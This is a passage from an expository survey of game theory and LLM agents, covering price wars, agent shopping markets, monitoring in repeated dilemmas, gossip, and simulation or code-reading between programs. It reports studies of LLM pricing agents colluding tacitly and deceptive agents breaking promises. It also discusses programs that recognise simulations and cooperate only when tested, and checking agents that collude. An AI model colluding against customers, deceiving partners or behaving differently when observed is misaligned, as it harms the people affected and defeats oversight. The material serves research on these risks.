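When consumers compare all five prices, a firm that charges slightly too much loses all its customers. It also can't wait long for a rival to give up, because besides its daily costs it pays a tax of 5% of its cash, which applies every day according to the published profit formula. A firm that starts with $500 and sells nothing would go bankrupt after about 50 days, compared with 250 days without the tax. The simulation's rules therefore make price wars unusually likely to bankrupt firms.

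The harm in this market therefore comes from competition, not from learning a hidden fact. Consumers never choose wrongly, because all the goods are the same. Each consumer gains by comparing more prices, but if the price war leaves a single firm, they all pay more later. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 firms survived the three-firm comparisons that ruined most of the others, so the outcome also depends on how a model sets prices.

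The lost gains from exchange are harder to measure. Sales generally fell as consumers compared more firms, because bankrupt firms no longer supplied anything. But a bankruptcy is not in itself a lost trade, and Karten and colleagues don't specify what the good is worth to a consumer, so the surplus can't be calculated. When they trained a small model to keep the market stable, the survival rate of its untrained rivals rose from zero to 68%, but the average price settled near $2, twice the unit cost.

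### More options to choose from

LLM buyers may not always pick the best offer in front of them, as consumers did in the price war. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market from Microsoft (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), agents for 100 customers looked for restaurants or building contractors among 300 businesses. A customer might want a particular dish, outdoor seating and live music. The agent searches, messages businesses, receives proposals and pays for one. If the purchase meets every requirement, the customer gains twice the average price of the items, minus the price paid. Otherwise, the customer loses the whole price.

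The agents did worse with more search results. When the number of results rose from 3 to 100, customers' total gain in the restaurant market fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. These are all old models now. The total gain can fall this much even when the number of good choices falls much less, because one wrong purchase at the average price cancels the gain from one right purchase. If every customer paid that price, a drop from 90% right to 64% right would cut the total gain by 65%.

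If the first three results were also among the hundred, an agent could have ignored the other 97 and done no worse. Blackwell's guarantee assumes that a decision-maker can ignore extra information without effort, but an LLM agent has to read the extra text and may be unable to disregard it. Competition doesn't explain the outcome, since more choice should help a buyer even if the businesses compete no harder. Strategic use of information doesn't explain it either, because the businesses learned nothing new that they could use against the customers.

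Bansal and colleagues suggest that two weaknesses combine. The first is that most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they saw, and some seemed to choose the wrong ones when the list was long. The second is that the agents strongly tended to accept the first proposal they received. In a separate test, they chose the first proposal between 60% and 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. This does harm when the first proposal is worse than the others, and an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to hear from one of them first. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted more businesses as the list grew, but its results did not improve.

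When the search returned only the three businesses that best matched the request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. They still had to ask about prices and amenities, so they could use relevant information when there was little else to read.

Bansal and colleagues offer their explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers could test it by showing agents all 100 results but holding back every proposal until the last has arrived, then presenting the proposals in random order. If the loss disappeared, the cause would be the agents' haste, but if it remained, the amount of text would be the more likely cause.

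## Hidden intentions: cooperating with a partner who may defect

Suppose two delivery companies let their agents carry each other's parcels whenever one has a half-empty van. Each agent does best when it puts its own company's parcels first and its partner still takes good care of the parcels it hands over. The companies exchange no money, so neither agent can pay the other for good results, and the only penalty for neglect is that the partner stops helping. Each agent would therefore benefit from knowing the other's intention, meaning whether it plans to keep its side of the arrangement even when it could gain by breaking it.

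A partner's intentions can stay hidden because an agent doesn't know what kind of partner it has, such as whether it returns favours or only takes them. Hao and colleagues call this incomplete information. Intentions can also stay hidden because the agent doesn't see what its partner did. This is a problem of monitoring, the means by which agents learn what others have done. An agent can face either problem without the other. It may know that its partner cares only about profit but never learn whether last week's parcels sat in a depot, or it may see every delivery time but not know how the partner will behave when a large order tempts it.

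### How much detection cooperation needs

The arrangement is a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both agents choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. An agent gets more by defecting whatever the other does (5 instead of 3, or 1 instead of 0), so in a single round two self-interested agents both defect.

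If the game repeats, a defector has future cooperation to lose. As with reputation, δ is the weight on the next round relative to this one. It can also stand for the chance that there is a next round. Suppose a partner notices a defection with probability m and defects in every round from then on. If it doesn't notice, it carries on cooperating. (This assumes that its own results don't give the defection away at once, as when a parcel can be late for many reasons.)

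A single defection gains 2 now. With probability m, it costs 2 in every later round, because the payoff drops from 3 to 1. Those losses are worth 2δ + 2δ² + … = 2δ/(1 − δ) today. Cooperation therefore holds only if

m × 2δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or m ≥ (1 − δ)/δ

| Weight on the next round (δ) | Lowest workable chance of detection (m) |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 11% |
| 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.6 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 100% |

The threshold is the same as for a provider that lies about its reliability, because in both cases the gain from cheating once equals the loss in each later round after getting caught. Below δ = 0.5, even perfect detection is not enough to sustain cooperation. The threshold also rises with the gain from defecting. If a lone defector got 7 instead of 5, that gain would double, and so would the required m, to 22% at δ = 0.9. At δ = 0.6, cooperation would be impossible.

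Meeting the threshold makes cooperation possible but not certain. If each agent expects the other to defect in every round, defecting is the best reply no matter how good the monitoring is.

### When a bad signal is a false alarm

Parcels are also late because of snow. Suppose there is an alarm that both agents can see. It goes off with probability m after a defection, but also with probability f after a round in which both cooperated, and any alarm ends cooperation for good. The condition becomes

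m ≥ (1 − δ)/δ + 2f

False alarms weaken deterrence in two ways. An honest agent risks punishment too, so defecting raises the risk only by m − f. The relationship will also probably end early, so an agent has less to lose by cheating. At δ = 0.9, a false-alarm rate of 10% raises the lowest m that sustains cooperation from 11% to 31%. Even if m is 90% and nobody ever cheats, a false alarm ends cooperation after ten rounds on average, which lowers the average payoff per round, weighted by δ, from 3 to 2.05.

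In 1984 the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed a cartel with this problem. Each member secretly chooses how much to produce, and all of them see only the market price. A low price may mean that someone overproduced or that customers bought less. In Green and Porter's equilibrium, a price below a set level starts a price war of fixed length. Nobody cheats, and every member can work that out, but the price wars still have to happen because cheating would otherwise be profitable. A temporary punishment also helps the two agents with the alarm. If they defect for only two rounds after each alarm and then cooperate again, their average payoff rises from 2.05 to 2.71, and neither gains by cheating. A single round would be too short to deter cheating.

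A cartel's cooperation harms its customers, so they benefit when sellers monitor each other poorly. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) describes experiments by Fish and colleagues in which LLM sellers kept prices high without any instruction to collude, partly because they expected rivals to retaliate against a price cut. When the researchers planted worries about a price war in the agents' reasoning, prices rose further.

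Punishment is harder to organise if each agent has its own private signal. Suppose that when both agents cooperate, each has an independent one-in-ten chance of a false alarm. When one agent gets a false alarm, the other usually hasn't, so an agent that responds by defecting will usually seem to its partner to have defected first. And if the agent trusts that its partner has been cooperating, it must conclude that the alarm was false, so it has no reason to punish. But if neither agent ever acts on its alarm, both can defect without being punished. The agents could compare their signals, provided that each has a reason to report honestly.

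### Reading an intention from a noisy action

Even agents that see every action may misread the intention behind it if actions sometimes go wrong. The simplest way to reciprocate is tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the partner's last move. If two agents use it, one accidental defection starts a chain of alternating retaliation, and a second accident can turn that into mutual defection. However small the error rate, in the long run they spend a quarter of their rounds in each of the four possible outcomes. Their average payoff is then 2.25 per round, the same as if they chose each move by tossing a coin.

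An agent can do better by estimating the chance that a defection was an accident. Suppose 10% of actions come out as the opposite of what the agent intended, and an agent is 95% sure that its partner means to cooperate. After one defection, it should put the chance of an accident at 68%. After two in a row, the chance that both were accidents falls to 19%, assuming the partner's intention stayed the same. An agent that was only 80% sure at the start should conclude after the first defection that it was probably deliberate.

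Mahadew and Shock (2026) built agents that reason like this in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*. The agents are small statistical programs, not LLMs, and they played 5,000 rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against tit-for-tat, they generally scored higher than similar programs that treated every defection as intentional. Against each other, they cooperated almost perfectly without noise, but between noise levels of 10% and 15%, mutual cooperation collapsed to 25% of rounds and their scores fell below those of the simpler programs. Once one agent retaliated, the other correctly inferred that it was hostile and retaliated too, which reinforced the first agent's inference.

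Something similar can happen between LLMs. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube, 2026), copies of Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, played 30 rounds of the dilemma with 10% of actions flipped. Each agent had a hidden instruction to be neutral, benevolent or deceptive. In one silent game between two neutral agents, one defected in round 6 to test the other. After that, each tended to return to cooperation just as the other retaliated, and both defected from round 20 until the end.

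When agents could write to each other, the chance that a neutral agent went back to cooperating after mutual defection rose from 9% to 22%. Neutral agents broke only about 1% of their promises to cooperate, while deceptive agents broke 84% of theirs.

In theory, agents should also forgive more when there is more noise, and *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they did. When a player that chose at random stayed in the tournament throughout, OpenAI's model cooperated after 23% of its partners' one-sided defections, up from 16%, and Google's Gemini did so after 11%, up from 3%.

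### When doubt about the partner helps

If two agents are known to be self-interested and both know which round is last, the threat of lost cooperation doesn't stop them from defecting. Both will defect in the last round, so neither has a reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. Each therefore gets 10 over ten rounds, instead of the 30 they would get by cooperating. Reputation fails in the expert markets for the same reason.

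In 1982 David Kreps, Paul Milgrom, John Roberts and Robert Wilson showed that a little doubt about the partner can restore cooperation. Suppose the partner has probability p of being a reciprocator, which cooperates until the other side defects, and otherwise always defects. Over ten rounds with a reciprocator, defecting throughout earns 5 + 9 = 14. Cooperating for nine rounds and defecting in the last earns 27 + 5 = 32, which is 18 more. With a partner that always defects, cooperating in the first round and defecting afterwards earns only 1 less than defecting throughout. Trying cooperation is therefore worthwhile if 18p ≥ 1 − p, or p ≥ 1/19, about 5%.

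A self-interested partner can work this out too. It earns about 14 if it defects at once and gives itself away, but nearly 30 if it poses as a reciprocator until shortly before the end. Both agents therefore cooperate for most of the game, even if neither is a reciprocator. Kreps and colleagues proved that the number of rounds with any defection has an upper limit that doesn't depend on the game's length. If an announcement proved that both agents were purely self-interested, they would lose nearly all of the gain from cooperating.

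Not knowing when the game will end has a similar effect, because agents can't reason backward from a last round. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), the prompt included the current round number but didn't mention that the game would end after fifteen rounds, and the agents cooperated 89% to 95% of the time up to the end. The paper's first version compared this result with the prediction that players always defect when they know which round is last. The second version corrects this comparison, because cooperation can be an equilibrium if players expect the game to continue.

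Doubt about others' intentions also protects a cheat. Tirapongprasert and colleagues placed one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones in a game where each agent either harvests a shared resource or helps to maintain it. When the agents could send messages, the deceptive agent's earnings per round rose from 3.76 to 7.13, while the others' fell from 2.14 to 1.38 each. Messages made the group more efficient, raising its total from 10.2 to 11.3, but increased the harm to the benevolent agents. A victim in a group can't stop cooperating only with the deceiver, as it could in a pair, because withholding maintenance hurts the other members too.

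An AI agent may have less doubt about its partner than a person would, because the partner may run on the same model. Less doubt should hurt cooperation by the usual logic, but an agent that expects such a partner to make the same choice may cooperate anyway. Suppose each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. If the partner matches the agent's choice with probability s and otherwise does the opposite, cooperating earns 3s on average and defecting earns s + 5(1 − s), so cooperating is better when s is above 5/7, or about 71%. If the partner instead matches with probability s and otherwise defects, the threshold falls to 1/3, or about 33%. This reasoning is controversial because choosing to cooperate does not *cause* the partner to do so.

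*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested how a partner's stated similarity affects cooperation by changing only the similarity percentage in the prompt. Nine models played a single-round game, with ten trials at each percentage. Six never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, switching between 60% and 80%. GPT-5.4 mini defected even at 100%. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often at 80%, in 70% of trials, but never at 100%.

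### What LLM agents do when they can see more

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly the effect of letting agents learn about past conduct. In its donation game, a donor can pay a cost c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. The donor becomes a recipient in the next round, and no pair meets twice. Giving costs c now and can bring in b a round later, so it is worthwhile if δ ≥ c/b and the next donor knows about it. If agents have no way to learn about past conduct, no future partner can notice a defection, so nobody should give.

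Zhu and colleagues then let each recipient broadcast a message about its donor. They set δ at 0.99 and told the agents to pursue their own long-term gain. Full cooperation would earn each agent 2 points per round.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip | Points per round without | Points per round with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning | 0% | 100% | 0 | 2.00 |
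| GPT-4o mini | 36% | 99% | 0.72 | 1.97 |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 0 | 1.96 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 0 | 1.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat | 0% | 94% | 0 | 1.87 |
| Kimi K2 | 0% | 73% | 0 | 1.45 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0% | 69% | 0 | 1.39 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 0.17 | 1.21 |

The game was endless in theory, but the published scores imply that each agent had only four turns as donor. Recipients' gossip conveyed more than facts, in tones that ranged from praise to harsh criticism. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a 1 or 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless the agents shared a convention that 1 was good. Even with that convention, several models cooperated less than with full messages. False gossip did limited damage, and with most models, two colluders who always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else earned less than the agents they attacked.

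In *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), AI models cooperated more with a lasting partner than with strangers whose records they could see. The study put six models through four social dilemmas and measured how much of the gain from full cooperation they achieved. They achieved 7% in single rounds, 59% with a fixed partner whose last three rounds they could see, and 32% when partners changed every round but brought a visible record. When the models could also see the records of the partner's own past partners, they achieved 23%. The margins of error are 10 to 14 percentage points, so the extra detail may have made no difference, but there is no sign that it helped. In theory it should help, because it shows whether a partner's past defection was an attack or a fair punishment. The models tended to respond harshly to the records. They defected against 80% to 100% of partners that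 had defected in the previous round, and they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no record.

Visibility also matters in larger groups. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), groups of ten agents decided in each of ten rounds how much of their wealth to put into a shared pool. The pool tripled and paid out equally, so each token contributed returned only 0.3 tokens to its contributor. When agents saw only the group's average, contributions started at about 55% of wealth and fell by roughly three percentage points per round. Showing each member's contribution offset that decline almost exactly.

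Hu and colleagues then had the agents play a single round with strangers and no history, where contributing nothing earns the most. GPT-4.1 gave very little, as the theory predicts when there are no later rounds. DeepSeek-V3 still gave about 4 of its 10 tokens, and Gemini 2.5 Flash remained generous.

In a similar game, *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) found that transparency raised LLM agents' contributions from about 35% to 60% of what they had. Human contributions rise by only about 6% under the same change, so LLM simulations may exaggerate the effect of transparency on people.

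### Incentives or wording

Agents may cooperate more under observation because they weigh the risk of detection against the gain from defecting, or only because they have learned from human writing that people behave better when watched. The theory more specifically predicts that cooperation depends on δ and that agents known to be self-interested do not cooperate if they know when the game ends.

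The reasoning models that Zhu and colleagues tested mostly matched both predictions. They cooperated when future payoffs mattered, stopped when the prompt heavily discounted those payoffs, and rarely cooperated in games with a known end, even when gossip was possible. Some of the chat models did cooperate in games with a known end.

In the experiments by Tewolde and colleagues, by contrast, changing δ made no difference with a fixed partner. This doesn't contradict the theory. Their dilemma has the same threshold as the one with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and they tried only δ values of 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9, all of which make cooperation possible when every action is visible. With changing partners, the agents cooperated more when another round was less likely, which is harder to explain as a response to incentives.

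Small models can also ignore future rounds entirely. *SODE* (Jung, Oh et al., 2026) quotes Qwen3-8B's reasoning in the third round of a 30-round game. The model calculated that if its partner cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 3p and defecting earns 4p + 1, which is always more. That is correct for one round but ignores the later ones. Jung and colleagues then added a reminder that the best move in one round may not give the highest total. The payoffs stayed the same, but the model became better at telling partners apart, and the gap between its cooperation rates with generous and exploitative partners grew from 53 to 80 percentage points.

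In the same study, models played single rounds with strangers who had a reputation score. Defecting earns more in a single round regardless of the stranger's score, but reasoning models cooperated 53 percentage points more often with high scorers than with low scorers. When told that future opponents would see their choice, these models cooperated only 12 points more often than when the choice was anonymous. For two ordinary chat models, the difference was 37 points for the stranger's score and 4 points for the visibility of their own choice. The stranger's reputation thus influenced cooperation far more than the model's own, although only the model's own reputation could affect its future payoffs.

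Changes in wording that convey no new information can have even larger effects. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave pairs of agents the same strategic personality in different formats and had them play ten rounds with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Two GPT-5.2 agents cooperated 98% of the time with a plain description and 23% with a more elaborate one, and their average payoff fell by 1.48 per round. Against scripted opponents, the same change in format moved cooperation by only 27 percentage points on average. Two LLM agents respond to each other's defections, so repeated play can magnify the effect of wording. The effect reached 78 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 but was no more than 8 for DeepSeek-V3.2. Showing the history of play as a story instead of a table changed cooperation by at most 6 points for GPT-5.2 and had no significant effect for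 the other models.

Other studies have found wording effects of various sizes:

- In *GT-HarmBench* (2026), adding explicit payoffs to a realistic story made 14 models choose the best outcome for the group 10.6 percentage points less often.
- *Simulating Cooperative Prosocial Behavior with Multi-Agent LLMs* found that agents' contributions depended significantly on whether the game's name was "Teamwork" or "Taxation".
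- Long and Teplica (2025), in *The AI in the Mirror*, told models, falsely, that they were playing against themselves. This changed contributions by up to 4.2 points out of 10. After the researchers rephrased the prompt and stopped repeating the rules and asking for reasons, the largest change was 1.3 points.
- Two of the models that Kundu and colleagues tested responded to similarity scores that were pure noise, and three cooperated when the prompt merely mentioned that a score existed but was unavailable.

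None of these experiments varied the chance of detection. In a direct test, researchers would tell agents the probability m that a defection is detected, and raise m from 5% to 20% under several wordings while keeping δ at 0.9. An agent that follows its incentives should never cooperate at 5%, but may start cooperating at some point above 11%. If the tested agents' behaviour changed more with the wording than with m, better monitoring would be an unreliable way to make them cooperate.

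## Making intentions visible: simulation, readable programs and conditional disclosure

Monitoring catches a defection only after it has happened. The delivery companies' agents would be safer if each knew beforehand what the other would do with its parcels. Unlike a person who promises to behave, a program can be copied and handed over for testing. A company can let a partner run its program in a sandbox, a sealed-off computer where the program can't affect anything outside, or let the partner read its code.

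Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023), in *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, discuss obstacles to simulating or analysing another company's agent. The company may not want to reveal trade secrets or private data along with the agent. Running or analysing the agent costs money. The agent disclosed may also differ from the one later deployed, because the company provides fake code, changes the code afterwards, or has an agent that can tell when it is being simulated.

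### Paying to look first

Suppose an agent, the truster, decides whether to hand a parcel to a partner it will never meet again. If the truster keeps the parcel, both get 0. If it hands the parcel over and the partner takes good care of it, both get 1. If the partner betrays the truster, the truster loses 1 and the partner gets 2. A self-interested partner would betray the truster, so the truster keeps the parcel and both get 0.

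Now let the truster pay c to simulate the partner's program before deciding. After a simulation, it trusts the program only if it is going to cooperate. If the partner's company submits a defecting program with probability q, the truster's average payoffs are:

- 1 − 2q if it trusts blindly
- 1 − q − c if it simulates first
- 0 if it walks away

Compared with blind trust, simulating avoids a loss of 1 with probability q, so it is worth q. If q were above c, the truster would never trust blindly, so defecting would never benefit the defector. If q were below c, the truster would never simulate, so defecting always would. An equilibrium with trust therefore needs q = c. The truster then earns 1 − 2c, which is better than walking away as long as c is below 1/2.

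The partner's company must also be indifferent between its two programs. A cooperative program earns 1 whether or not the truster simulates it, while a defecting program earns 2 if the truster trusts without simulating and 0 if it simulates. The two programs earn the same on average when the truster simulates half the time. The truster is betrayed when the program defects and the truster doesn't simulate it, which happens with probability c/2.

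| Price of looking (c) | Partner defects | Betrayals | Truster earns | Partner earns | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 40% | 20% | 0.20 | 1 | 60% |
| 0.20 | 20% | 10% | 0.60 | 1 | 80% |
| 0.10 | 10% | 5% | 0.80 | 1 | 90% |
| 0.02 | 2% | 1% | 0.96 | 1 | 98% |

Harm falls in proportion to the price of simulating the partner, but it reaches zero only when simulation is free. If the partner never defected, the truster would stop paying to simulate, and defecting would become profitable again. The truster simulates half the time at every price in the table, so cheaper simulation reduces harm by making the partner defect less often.

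The partner earns 1 at every inspection price below 1/2, so its company gains a lot by bringing the price below that level but nothing by lowering it further, although the truster would benefit. A low price doesn't guarantee trust, because in another equilibrium the partner nearly always defects and the truster walks away without inspecting.

In an example from Kovařík and colleagues, Alice is deciding whether to let a company's AI manage her savings of $100,000. If the AI cooperates, Alice and the company gain $25,000 each, but it could instead defect and take everything. When a simulation costs $7,000, the AI defects 7% of the time and Alice simulates it five times out of six, so theft occurs in about 1.2% of cases. Kovařík and colleagues prove that if lack of trust in the simulated player is the only obstacle to cooperation, cheap enough simulation allows an equilibrium that is better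 for both sides.

The proof assumes that a simulation shows exactly what the deployed program will do. If a defecting program instead recognises a simulation with probability e, and cooperates when it does, the partner in the parcel game defects with probability c/(1 − e). With c at 0.1 and e at 0.4, defections rise from 10% to 17% and betrayals from 5% to 8%. If e is above one-half, trust breaks down even when simulation is free, because a defecting program earns more than a cooperative one however often the truster simulates.

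In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) prove a related result. If both players can change what their programs do without changing what the other side sees, the only stable outcomes in which neither player randomises are those of the ordinary game. In a prisoner's dilemma, that means mutual defection. The paper's example is a player that sees only how a program responds to a set of test inputs. These tests can't deter cheating on other inputs unless the program can't distinguish those inputs from the tests. An attester that vouches for an agent's quality has the same problem.

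### When simulation does harm

Some cooperation depends on privacy. In another of Kovařík and colleagues' examples, two people can start a business that earns each of them 100. One of them protects the profits with a four-letter password. If the other guesses it, they can steal the money and get 200, leaving the password's owner with −10, but a wrong guess leads to jail and a payoff of −999. With 456,976 possible passwords, guessing isn't worth the risk. But if the would-be thief can cheaply simulate the owner's choice of password, theft becomes safe. The owner foresees this and refuses to start the business, so neither earns the 100.

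Simulation can even hurt the player who uses it. In a third example, being able to simulate may reduce that player's earnings from 2 to 1. The other player knows its choice will be visible, so it commits to an aggressive one, much like the agent that openly demanded $9 out of $10. In games where one side's gain is always the other's loss, simulation can help only the player who uses it.

### Programs that read each other

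Only one side can look in the parcel game, but in 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed games in which both sides can. Each player submits a program, which receives the other program's code and then chooses the player's move. A program equilibrium is a set of programs in which no player would gain by submitting a different one.

Two players can cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, if each submits a program that cooperates when the other's code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Each then earns 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's program defects and that player earns at most 1, so cooperation is an equilibrium. Cooperation in repeated play requires a high enough chance of detecting defection and players who care enough about future payoffs, but here the punishment comes in the same round.

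Tennenholtz proved that programs that read each other's code can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure if the others tried to punish it. *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form* (2017) notes that players can sustain the same outcomes by repeating a game. These outcomes include mutual defection, so readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation.

Comparing code is also a fragile basis for trust. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that two programs that follow the same rule defect against each other if one is written in C++ and the other in Python. Researchers have developed two designs that are more robust.

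One program searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and cooperates only if it finds one within a set length. No opponent can exploit this program, because the proof guarantees the opponent's cooperation. Two copies of the program will cooperate with each other if their length limit is high enough, even though each first needs a proof about the other. This follows from a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Roughly, if one can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, then one can prove the statement itself. A proof that both copies cooperate would cause both to cooperate, so such a proof exists and the copies can find it.

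The other design, by Caspar Oesterheld, relies on simulation. The program cooperates outright with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program against itself and copies the result. Two such programs always cooperate. Without ε, they would simulate each other forever. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations ends after 20 runs on average. A program that always defects then earns 1.2 against this one instead of 3.

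In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prefer simulation to proof because it is more practical and treats programs alike if they act alike. But Oesterheld's program doesn't generally work with three or more players. The paper also proves that simulation can't achieve every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

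### Knowing only roughly what the partner is

Agents will often know something about a partner without having its full code. Duclaux and colleagues tested how much they need to know, using eight simple programs that play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. Each program gets a hint about which of the eight it is facing. It cooperates if, given the hint, its opponent is likely enough to be one it would cooperate with.

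When programs required a probability of 80%, every equilibrium led to mutual defection if the hint removed 47% of the uncertainty about the opponent. At 48%, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread reached it. The threshold was 14% for programs that required a probability of only 50%, while programs that required certainty needed full transparency. The jump may be so sharp because there are only eight programs, each with a yes-or-no rule. The jump also depends on an unproved assumption about the length of certain proofs. Under the opposite assumption, high transparency still produced full cooperation, but there was no single threshold.

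Duclaux and colleagues treat this cooperation as a danger because they are mainly concerned that AI agents meant to check one another might collude instead. The people who rely on those checks, like a cartel's customers, are better off if the agents know little about each other.

A hint about another agent's program can be a single number. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (Oesterheld et al., 2022) studies programs that receive only a noisy measure of how different they are. Each program cooperates if the measure is at or below its threshold. Suppose cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 3. Both agents set their threshold at 10, and the measure is the difference between the two thresholds plus random noise between 0 and 10. Because the thresholds are the same, the measure never exceeds 10, so both agents always cooperate and each gets a payoff of 2.

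If one agent secretly lowers its threshold to 9, the measure rises by 1 for both. That agent now cooperates 80% of the time and its partner 90%. The first agent saves 0.2 in costs but loses 0.3 in benefits, so it ends up worse off. If cooperation gave the partner only 1.5, the first agent would lose 0.15 in benefits and end up better off. This kind of cooperation therefore needs a benefit at least twice the cost.

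It also needs a limit on the noise. If the measure could come out arbitrarily high by chance, agents could guarantee mutual cooperation only by cooperating whatever the reading, and then either could defect without consequence. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* proves that no fully cooperative equilibrium exists in that case.

In practice, someone has to measure the similarity. Kundu and colleagues, whose models responded to stated similarity percentages, also computed real scores for pairs drawn from five models. The models often gave different answers on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, so scores based on how often their answers matched were low, and the models achieved only about 2% of the possible gain from cooperating. When each model read the other's answers and reasoning and judged the similarity itself, the scores were much higher, and the models achieved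 62%.

The models and the game were the same in both cases, so the extra cooperation came from a measure that made the agents look more similar. Agreement on personality and moral questions produced about 72%, but similar answers to those questions are weak evidence of what a partner will do with a parcel. An agent that intends to defect also has an incentive to look similar.

### LLMs that write and read strategies

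Human programmers have found it hard to write programs that use an opponent's code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) reports that in a 2013 tournament where programs received each other's source code, the top three programs ignored it and played randomly. LLMs may do better because they can both read and write programs.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) first tested how well models can predict a program's behaviour from its code. The models read 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and judged whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time when the researchers had removed comments and revealing class names, and 84% when they had scrambled every name in the code. Those models are now old, and newer ones would probably make fewer mistakes.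 But the programs came from a public library and weren't written to fool a reader, so the results don't show how well models can read deceptive code. The test also used only one kind of partner, and a program that cooperates with an unconditional cooperator may behave quite differently towards others.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then had copies of Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each program could read its opponent's code during play. After every ten rounds of the dilemma, both agents saw the results and each other's code, and could rewrite their own. They did this ten times. Some agents were told only to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and some to deceive where it helped.

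The deceptive agents tried to exploit their opponents more often but did not do much better than them. All three kinds tended to earn the most against the cooperative agents, which lost only a moderate amount to the others. In a calculation of which kind would spread in a population, either the cooperative or the deceptive agents could take over in the dilemma, depending on the starting mix. In a second game, where players collect coins on a grid and can hurt each other by taking coins of the wrong colour, the agents that simply maximised their payoff always took over.

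Readable code may have contributed little to the cooperation. The programs used their opponent's code most in the first version and much less in later ones. In the dilemma, they became simpler and converged on rules like tit-for-tat, which need only the history of play. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner report no comparison in which the code was hidden, so repeated play alone might have produced similar results.

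Glass uses short texts instead of code. Each of nine entrants has a text that describes when it would share a sum of money with another entrant and when it would keep all of it. Claude Opus 4.6 reads both entrants' texts and applies the deciding entrant's text to the other entrant. Entrants cannot retaliate in later rounds, so they can respond only to what the other's text reveals. The rule "share if and only if the other would share with me" scored highest. Always sharing came second to last, and always keeping all the money came last.

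An LLM judge can recognise the same rule in different words, which a comparison of code can't do, but it can also misread a text. Two other models agreed with the judge, Claude Opus 4.6, on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions, and the disputed cases were all borderline. When two entrants would each share only if the other did, their texts were equally consistent with both sharing and both refusing, and the judge chose sharing.

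The game favours conditional sharing in two ways. Receiving one share makes up for giving five, so an entrant loses little by being generous to other sharers. And because the judge carries out the text, an entrant can't promise one thing and do another. A company that publishes a description of its agent's strategy doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow it.

### Revealing private facts on condition

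Readable programs could also help agents that hide facts from each other, such as their reservation prices. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) models a game in which each agent submits a program that uses the others' programs to decide what to do and to whom to reveal the agent's private facts.

Suppose a buyer and a seller have valuations anywhere between 0 and 1, as in the split-the-difference game. Each submits a program that checks whether the other's program matches. If it does, the program reveals its agent's true valuation and trades at the midpoint whenever that benefits both. If the programs don't match, it reveals nothing and refuses to trade. Every worthwhile trade goes through, so efficiency is 100%, above Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit of 84%. An agent that submits a different program can't trade, so it gains nothing.

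DiGiovanni and Clifton prove a general version. Programs like these can sustain any achievable outcome that gives each agent at least what it could expect if the others pooled their private facts, kept them from it and punished it. The theorem has demanding assumptions:

- Agents can verify disclosures. An agent can stay silent but can't present a false fact as true.
- Programs are binding, and each can respond to the others.
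- Agents share a trustworthy random signal, which they need for outcomes that involve chance.
- Agents agree at the start on how likely each possible set of private facts is.

The result doesn't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite because it requires verification, whereas their traders can lie about their valuations. Verification is also the hardest condition to meet in bargaining. A buyer can inspect a bike's frame, but nobody can inspect a reservation price, which exists only in the principal's mind. Even a verified copy of an agent's instructions proves only what the principal told the agent, and a principal who expects disclosure can write down a false limit.

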